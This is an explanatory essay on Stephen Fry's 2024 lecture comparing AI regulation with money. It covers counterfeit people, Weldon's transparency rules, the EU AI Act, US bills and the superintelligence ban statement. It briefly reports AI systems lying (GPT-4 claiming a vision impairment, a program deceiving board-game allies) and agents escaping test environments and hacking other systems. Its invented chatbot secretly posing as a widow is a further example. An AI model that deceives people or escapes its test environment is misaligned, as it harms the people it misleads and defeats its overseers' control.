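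Regulating AI like money would mean licensing the largest developers, requiring reserves or insurance against the damage their systems do, checking the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities, and giving inspectors access to the models. Other countries would have to agree to the same minimum standards.

### A forged note and a chatbot called Maureen

An invented example shows how far the comparison between AI and money goes. A customer in Cork pays a baker with a forged fifty-euro note. The same week, the baker's widowed father joins an online group for bereaved people and befriends Maureen, a chatbot secretly run by a company that sells prepaid funerals.

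Only the central banks of the euro area may issue euro notes, so a genuine note can only come from them. But three companies had a part in making Maureen. One trained the model, another wrote her personality, and the funeral company put her in the group.

The baker can tilt the note to see the hologram, and if she forgets, her bank's counting machine will probably catch a fake. Her father has only Maureen's messages to go on, and a real widow could have written all of them.

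The law punishes anyone who forges a banknote or knowingly passes one on. The baker still loses her fifty euros, because central banks don't refund forgeries. In Maureen's case, the funeral company is the obvious culprit, but Dennett would also hold the developers liable for misuse of their products "and of the products of their products".

Both frauds damage trust in much the same way. If enough forged fifties circulate, bakers stop taking fifties, even genuine ones. If the father learns what Maureen is, he may stop confiding in strangers, though most of the strangers in that group are grieving people telling the truth. Honest people suffer because of the forgers in both cases, and this parallel is the best part of Dennett's comparison.

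The analogy with money fails when it comes to detecting fakes. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on genuine banknotes that many photocopiers recognise and refuse to copy. His watermark would go on the fakes instead, and fraudsters have every reason to leave it off. Copying the method of money exactly would mean marking genuine people, so that everyone who posts in a bereavement group would first have to prove who they are. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, worried about this kind of overreaction. He thought the effort to avoid trusting the wrong machines could produce a surveillance society, and that fear of deception could itself destroy trust.

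### Objections from the history and nature of money

Schliesser also doubts the history, arguing that forgery mainly harmed the sovereign by weakening his control over the currency in which he collected taxes and paid his debts. He adds that forged coins could even help trade when gold and silver were short. Tim Worstall, a commenter on his post, distinguishes coins made from cheap metal, which destroy confidence, from good coins struck outside the king's mint, which only deprive the king of his fee.

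Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, builds on this distinction to ask who gains from a ban on counterfeit people. It speculates that educated professionals fear AI because it erodes their advantage, and cites studies in which the least skilled workers gained most from using it. The blog concedes that this does not address Dennett's worries about manipulation. But Worstall's point creates a difficulty for Fry, because a licence to issue AI would be valuable and its most likely holders are the corporations whose greed he condemns. Regulators would have to keep licences open to newcomers to avoid protecting those corporations from competition.

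TidBITS raised a different doubt, about cryptocurrency, when it recommended the lecture. If money can escape the authorities, it may be a poor model for controlling anything. However, most people who hold bitcoin eventually want to spend it on ordinary things such as rent, and the exchanges that convert it into euros need licences and have to identify their customers. Governments can therefore regulate bitcoin at the exchanges even though nobody controls the network. AI could be regulated at similar points, including data centres, cloud services and app stores, although a criminal running a small model on his own computer would avoid all of them.

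Commercial banks create most money by making loans, under licence and supervision, and Fry's rules would put AI companies in a somewhat similar position. The comparison with money can therefore hold even though AI has no central bank. It doesn't hold for models that developers publish for anyone to download, because these work without anyone's approval, whereas a bank's deposits are worthless unless other banks accept them.

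The hardest objection is that money must be scarce to be worth anything, so every forged note slightly lowers the value of the rest, whereas copying an AI model doesn't reduce the value of other models. Nor could any authority sensibly set the quantity of AI as it sets interest rates. This defeats the comparison as a general theory of AI regulation. It does less damage to Dennett's original version, because he wanted to protect people's confidence that a stranger is a person, which is scarce and which each Maureen does reduce. A reader of the newsletter by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, observes that currency works because of constraints built into its design, "not just laws". Anyone releasing downloadable software would have to build in such constraints beforehand, and users might still be able to remove them.

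### Weldon's five rules

Marcus Weldon's response to the lecture offers something more specific. Weldon proposes five kinds of transparency, which he sees as one way to stop AI systems from fraudulently posing as human:

- Identification: an AI system must say what it is when a person asks.
- Validity: it must reveal its goals, where its training data came from and how accurately it answers known tests.
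- Influence: if it recommends content, moderates a community or takes part in one, it must reveal its presence and the principle it follows, such as maximum engagement.
- Benevolence: it must not use what it learns about people to their material detriment.
- Explanation: it must give its main reasons in plain language, and say which other answers would be likelier if the facts were different.

The third rule directly addresses Fry's complaint about Facebook, and would have required the funeral company to declare Maureen on her first day. The first is weaker, because the father would have to suspect something before he asked. A system may also lie when asked, as GPT-4 did when it claimed to have a vision impairment. Benevolence forbids a use of data instead of revealing one, so it is not about transparency. The fifth rule is the hardest to enforce, because a model can produce a fluent explanation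 that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Weldon compares his rules with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Both have the weakness of addressing the machine, which cannot be fined. Weldon names no regulator, penalty or responsible company. The comparison with money is vague about duties but offers many institutions, so the two proposals are more useful together.

### The law in December 2026

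The European Union has adopted part of Dennett's idea. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule covers any system that talks to users, whether or not the Act classes it as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that an organisation that puts its own brand on a chatbot counts as a provider, so the rule applies well beyond the big developers.

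The Act separately requires generative systems to mark what they produce. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, systems already on sale in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has just passed. The rules for high-risk systems were also due in August but will not apply until December 2027.

Unlike Weldon's first rule, the Act requires the program to be labelled even if the father doesn't ask. But the label protects him only if it puts him on his guard, and Dennett believed that even experts can hardly help treating a fluent machine as a person. The father may therefore still buy the funeral even if he knows that Maureen is a program.

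The Act's penalties are closer to those in banking law than to Dennett's life sentences. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Since August the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. Bloomberg, as summarised by Reuters, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act mostly does not cover countries, however, because it exempts systems that states use only for military or national security purposes.

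The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a banking licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside the largest American banks, and make developers liable to third parties for unintended harm their models cause. If Congress passed either, American law would be stricter in some ways than Europe's.

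Fry proposed that AI be regulated "multilaterally", and this part of his proposal has made the least progress. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what these were. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. In September, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Talks on currency forgery were at roughly the same stage before the 1929 treaty, although France and Hungary were not competing over printing technology as the US and China are over AI.

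### Conscience against greed

Fry wants the public to press leaders for such rules. The groups he calls on include judges, the police, unions, students and pensioners, according to King's College London. He said the best he could do to get leaders and companies to put greed aside was to repeat the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to remember their humanity.

Bertrand Russell presented the manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Einstein had signed it days before he died that April. The manifesto asked governments to recognise that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and to settle their disputes by other means. This appeal to conscience had little immediate effect on governments. The world had a few thousand nuclear warheads in 1955 and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. But the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and worked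 on ideas that later helped arms treaty negotiators. The ban on testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere followed in 1963, after parents had learned that fallout was getting into their children's milk and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers.

Much of that was due to self-interest, which the manifesto had also appealed to by warning that the whole human race was in danger. Fry's problem is harder because an AI company can grow rich while other people bear the damage, whereas a nuclear war would have killed the leaders who started it. If greed is as strong as he says, asking greedy people to remember their humanity is unlikely to work.

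The appeal makes more sense if it is meant for everybody else. Voters, judges and pensioners mostly have no financial stake in the next model, and they can elect people who will make misuse expensive. A company that cares only about money will still label its chatbots if hiding them would cost it 3 per cent of its turnover. But the public has to care enough to keep up the pressure, and Fry accuses it of "moral indolence". In an interview for Humanists UK's *Stephen Fry warns of ethical crisis in AI*, he said that humane values "may have to be fought for", and admitted that this was depressing "for cowards like me".

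## How the lecture was reported and what Fry has said since

Fry wanted the public to put pressure on its leaders, but news coverage of the lecture focused mostly on his insult to Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Elon Musk, who owns X. He called them "the worst polluters in human history".

### The worst polluters in human history

Fry was describing cultural pollution. According to GMX, he told the audience that they and their children "cannot breathe the air or swim in the waters of our culture" without taking in "toxic particulates and stinking effluvia" from the two men's companies. GMX also reported that he was attacking "the environmental impacts of their platforms", but none of the remarks it quotes are about the physical environment.

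The mistake is understandable, because the technology companies can also be criticised for their actual emissions. Dočekal's weekly newsletter *Apple Intelligence won't be in the EU any time soon* (2024) quoted the same passage from a BBC report. Two items later, it cited a *Guardian* estimate that emissions from data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple may be 7.62 times the official figures.

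Fry added that the pair were "worse than any chemical plant ever". Taken literally, this is absurd, because the 1984 leak from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal killed thousands of people. The comparison works better as an image. A polluter keeps the profit while people downstream bear the damage, and a family that never opens Facebook still lives among voters and classmates who do. But users write most of what appears on a platform, whereas a factory makes its own effluent. Harmful posts are also harder to identify than mercury in a river, because people disagree about which posts are harmful. Fry's complaint about algorithms that promote anger avoids this problem, since a regulator could restrict how a company promotes posts without judging each one.

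The known news coverage is small for such a famous speaker: a BBC report, a short item by GMX and an article in the student paper, Roar News. GMX paired Fry with Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, who on the same day called X Musk's "one-man hyper-partisan hobby horse". The item mentioned AI only near the end and, like the university's press release, left out the comparison with money. Roar News did report that proposal, but described Fry's attack on the two men as a complaint about their "abuse of AI". The passage about polluted culture concerns their platforms, though machine learning chooses much of what those platforms show.

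Less than a month later, Fry spoke about Musk again in a radio interview with Andrew Marr. HuffPost UK's *Stephen Fry Shares His Candid Thoughts On 'Woeful' And 'Narcissistic' Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that he left Twitter because of its new owner, whose "self-obsessed inability to take criticism" reminded him of Donald Trump. The charge of pollution doesn't depend on this complaint about Musk's character, since a better-tempered owner could run the same feed for the same advertisers.

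### Two versions of the press release

King's College London (2024) issued its press release on 13 September, the day after the lecture. The copy sent out that day by a distribution service called Public names Zuckerberg and Musk and includes the lines about polluters and the chemical plant. The copy on the university's own website, as it stood in March 2026, has a milder sentence in the same place, which says that Fry criticised "the impact social media companies have had on society" and his own utopian hopes for them, and names neither man. The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, and neither gives a reason for the difference. The website's written account therefore omits the most widely quoted line of the evening, but the video on the same page shows the full lecture.

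### Exercise for the brain

Roar News asked Fry what young people who have grown up in such an environment should do. He was fairly hopeful. He had noticed a return to pleasures that need no smartphone, such as playing outside with friends. He also said that people who no longer work in the fields now lift weights and run in gyms, and suggested that they may find new ways to exercise their brains too.

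The gym is a less encouraging precedent than Fry made it sound. People who worked in the fields got exercise by doing their jobs, whereas going to a gym takes time, money and willpower. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that nearly a third of the world's adults get too little exercise. If thinking becomes optional in the same way, some people will do a lot of it and others hardly any.

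A TidBITS reader offered a more encouraging example. People still play chess and hold tournaments, even though chess programs beat almost everyone. But chess is a game, while people write most letters and reports because somebody needs them. Schoolwork falls in between, since students write essays for practice rather than because anyone needs the essays. The PRINT column that praised Fry's lecture also quoted the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared doing assignments with ChatGPT to "bringing a forklift into the weight room".

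Fry spoke about AI at Bett, an educational technology show in London, on 22 January 2025. LBC's *Sir Stephen Fry says AI is ‘not immune from contamination’* (2025) reports his worry that AI can do "too much" and could "ruin" the experience of being alive. He gave competitive sport as an example of something technology can harm. But he also thought AI could be of "unbelievable use" in education if it taught by the Socratic method, questioning a child instead of supplying answers. He later told Steinbauer-Lewis that education means drawing out what is already in a student, not "stuffing a head".

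An experiment in a Turkish high school partly supports him. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils mathematics exercises, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with one that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some with no chatbot. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in the exam that followed, which everyone took without a chatbot. The hints largely removed this harm, but pupils who received them did no better in the exam than those who had practised alone.

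### Admirers and sceptics

Readers of the published text were mostly enthusiastic. Bownds called the lecture "brilliant". In PRINT, Benneworth-Gray found it "incredible, terrifying, thought-provoking", though he added a gleeful footnote about Fry mixing up Dartford and Dartmouth. The recommendation in TidBITS drew 23 comments, including one from a reader who had read the text three times and sent it to colleagues. Another commenter thought Fry "brilliant at predicting the future course (and threats) of technology", although Fry had said in the lecture that people lack this talent.

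The most substantial doubts at TidBITS were about the manifesto on nuclear weapons that Fry closed with. One participant noted that everybody understands how a bomb destroys, that individuals can use AI to their benefit, and that corporations are the main force behind AI but have no bombs. Another replied that people once planned to use nuclear explosives peacefully too, for mining and spacecraft propulsion. Fry had rejected the idea of regulating AI like a weapon and borrowed only the manifesto's appeal to humanity, so these differences don't undermine his argument. The point about corporations even helps him, since it explains why he talked so much about greed.

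On Mumsnet, a commenter under a post by RethinkingLife called Fry an unintelligent person's idea of an intelligent person, attacked his views on women's rights and asked why anyone should trust him on AI. The post had quoted his list of machine deceptions and a passage from a scientific survey. These criticisms of Fry have no bearing on whether, for example, a program lied to its allies in a board game. Praise for him is no better as evidence, such as that of a TidBITS reader who was confident that Fry described the technology correctly because "he's been a serious geek for decades".

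A speaker's authority matters more when listeners cannot check the reasons for a claim. According to Open Culture, the video Fry presented in July 2024 described a "$100 billion plan with a 70 percent risk of killing us all". Nobody can test the 70 percent figure directly, so its credibility rests entirely on the judgement of whoever produced it. Fry failed to foresee what social media would do, which is a fair reason not to accept the figure on his word. That failure has no bearing on his comparison of AI with money, because anyone who knows how banks work can assess it.

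### Sewage and yellow dye

At Bett, Fry extended the charge of pollution from social media to AI. He said parents already worry about the "raw sewage" of hatred and grooming that reaches their children through apps. He said AI is not immune because "it is entirely composed of everything out there", and he feared that people would add more "meaningless and useless nonsense" to it. According to LBC, he again named countries, corporations and criminals as those who might control the technology. He also said that AI should "declare itself", as Dennett had demanded.

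In July 2025 he described one way the contamination could spread on the Humanists UK podcast. Developers may teach their systems that all human lives have equal value, he said, but Russia and China have their own AI, with "a totally different ethical framework". He thought it naive to suppose that one system could not infiltrate another, since yellow dye put into the Pacific reaches the Atlantic because there is really only one ocean. When he warned about authoritarian governments' AI at CogX in 2023, he had stressed that they would build their own systems, rather than the risk of leaks between systems.

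Two studies from 2025 disagree about how often chatbots repeat pro-Russian falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a network of pro-Russian websites and found that they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test and found a rate of 5 per cent. They thought the chatbots mostly went wrong on questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. If they are right, better reporting on neglected subjects would help more than blocking foreign text.

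Fry's image also leaves out what happens after a company collects its data. Developers filter the text and then train the model further on examples of good answers. A waterworks would be a closer comparison than an ocean, because its water depends on the treatment as well as the source. This comparison fits his worry about Russia and China quite well, because it makes the values of whoever runs the works more important.

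Fry's podcast remarks fit less well with what he said about blame at King's. There he told his audience "We are the danger" and repeated the word "greed" for emphasis. On the podcast he said that humanity looks like a cage of rabid dogs from a distance, but that the people one meets on a bus or in a pub are mostly reasonable and humorous. He guessed that if people were seeds, a gardener would throw away only about 2 per cent.

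Both descriptions could be true if decent people behave greedily inside organisations that reward greed. A manager who delays a profitable product for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. This pressure is a better argument for regulation than the claim that everyone is greedy, because a rule that binds every company lets the careful manager wait without losing customers to rivals.

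### Poems, jokes and conversation

Fry's opinion of chatbots as conversation partners seems to have improved. In 2023 he dismissed them as "advanced autocorrect", but two years later he told Steinbauer-Lewis that they were "intriguingly good at" philosophical discussion. He said that seeming intelligent is sometimes as good as being intelligent.

Fry was less impressed by chatbots' writing. None had made him laugh, and he had enjoyed machine-written poems only as experiments. He made an exception for haiku, admitting that he could not tell a machine's from a master's, but he said this was because the form had never moved him.

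Other readers also have trouble telling AI writing from human writing. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed more than 1,600 people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by a chatbot. The participants correctly guessed whether a poem was by a person or the chatbot slightly less than half the time, and on average they rated the imitations higher. Few of them knew much about poetry, so the result doesn't discredit Fry's taste, but it does show that readers can find feeling in a poem whose author may have had none. Fry himself allowed that AI would improve, saying "It will never be this primitive again".

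Fry discussed the subject again in Intentism's *Interview with Sir Stephen Fry on AI and the future of Creativity* (May 2026), answering a question on video. The question, from an art movement that stresses the creator's intention, combined two complaints, that companies take artists' work without permission and that intelligence without consciousness can never produce anything profound. Payment and consent could settle only the first. The interviewers conceded that nobody creates from nothing, and Fry had already told Steinbauer-Lewis that human writing may be "almost as stochastic" as a machine's, meaning almost as much a matter of probabilities. Originality is therefore a weak basis for the second complaint. Fry's own argument was that people feel, which may explain why a person wants to write a poem but doesn't prove that a machine's poem must be shallow.

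### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 Fry went beyond regulation and signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement was by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, counted more than a thousand signatories besides the famous names. PC Gamer conveyed their range with the phrase "from Sir Stephen Fry to Steve Bannon" in the headline of *One thing most of us seem to agree on*.

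The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement as reposted the following March, contains both conditions.

This was a considerable change from 2017, when Fry told the Hay audience that no technology had ever been stopped. King's notice for the 2024 lecture still quoted him as saying that a cat seemed to be out of the bag, and that it could "outrun anyone". The ban also differs from his comparison with money. A bank can open once it satisfies a regulator's published standards, but the statement names no regulator and doesn't say how much agreement would be enough. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was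 "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles a banking licence with very demanding conditions.

Fry's own comment on the statement is hard to reconcile with that reading. He called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that "by definition" it would be a power people could "neither understand nor control". But superintelligence is defined only as outperforming people, and the statement leaves scientists to settle whether people could control it. If Fry were right, the first condition could never be met and the ban would be permanent.

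He also said there was "no need" for superintelligence to get the most from AI. A year earlier, in the video described by Open Culture, he had mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that stopping AI development could be a mistake, because AI might have prevented some other catastrophe. The institute's answer is to keep developing controllable tools for fields such as health and energy. That would meet Bostrom's objection if such tools were enough to prevent the catastrophe, but Fry can't promise that they would be, given his low opinion of forecasts.

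Fry had worried before about losing control of machines. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had warned in the same video of "amoral psychopaths that never sleep". Two months later, at King's, Fry ranked misuse above the machines' own faults. The two views are consistent if misuse is the more urgent problem with today's systems and loss of control is the greater danger from later ones.

The institute published a poll of American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64 per cent said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who doesn't support the status quo may be unsure. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence that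 Fry's call for public pressure has potential supporters, at least in the United States.
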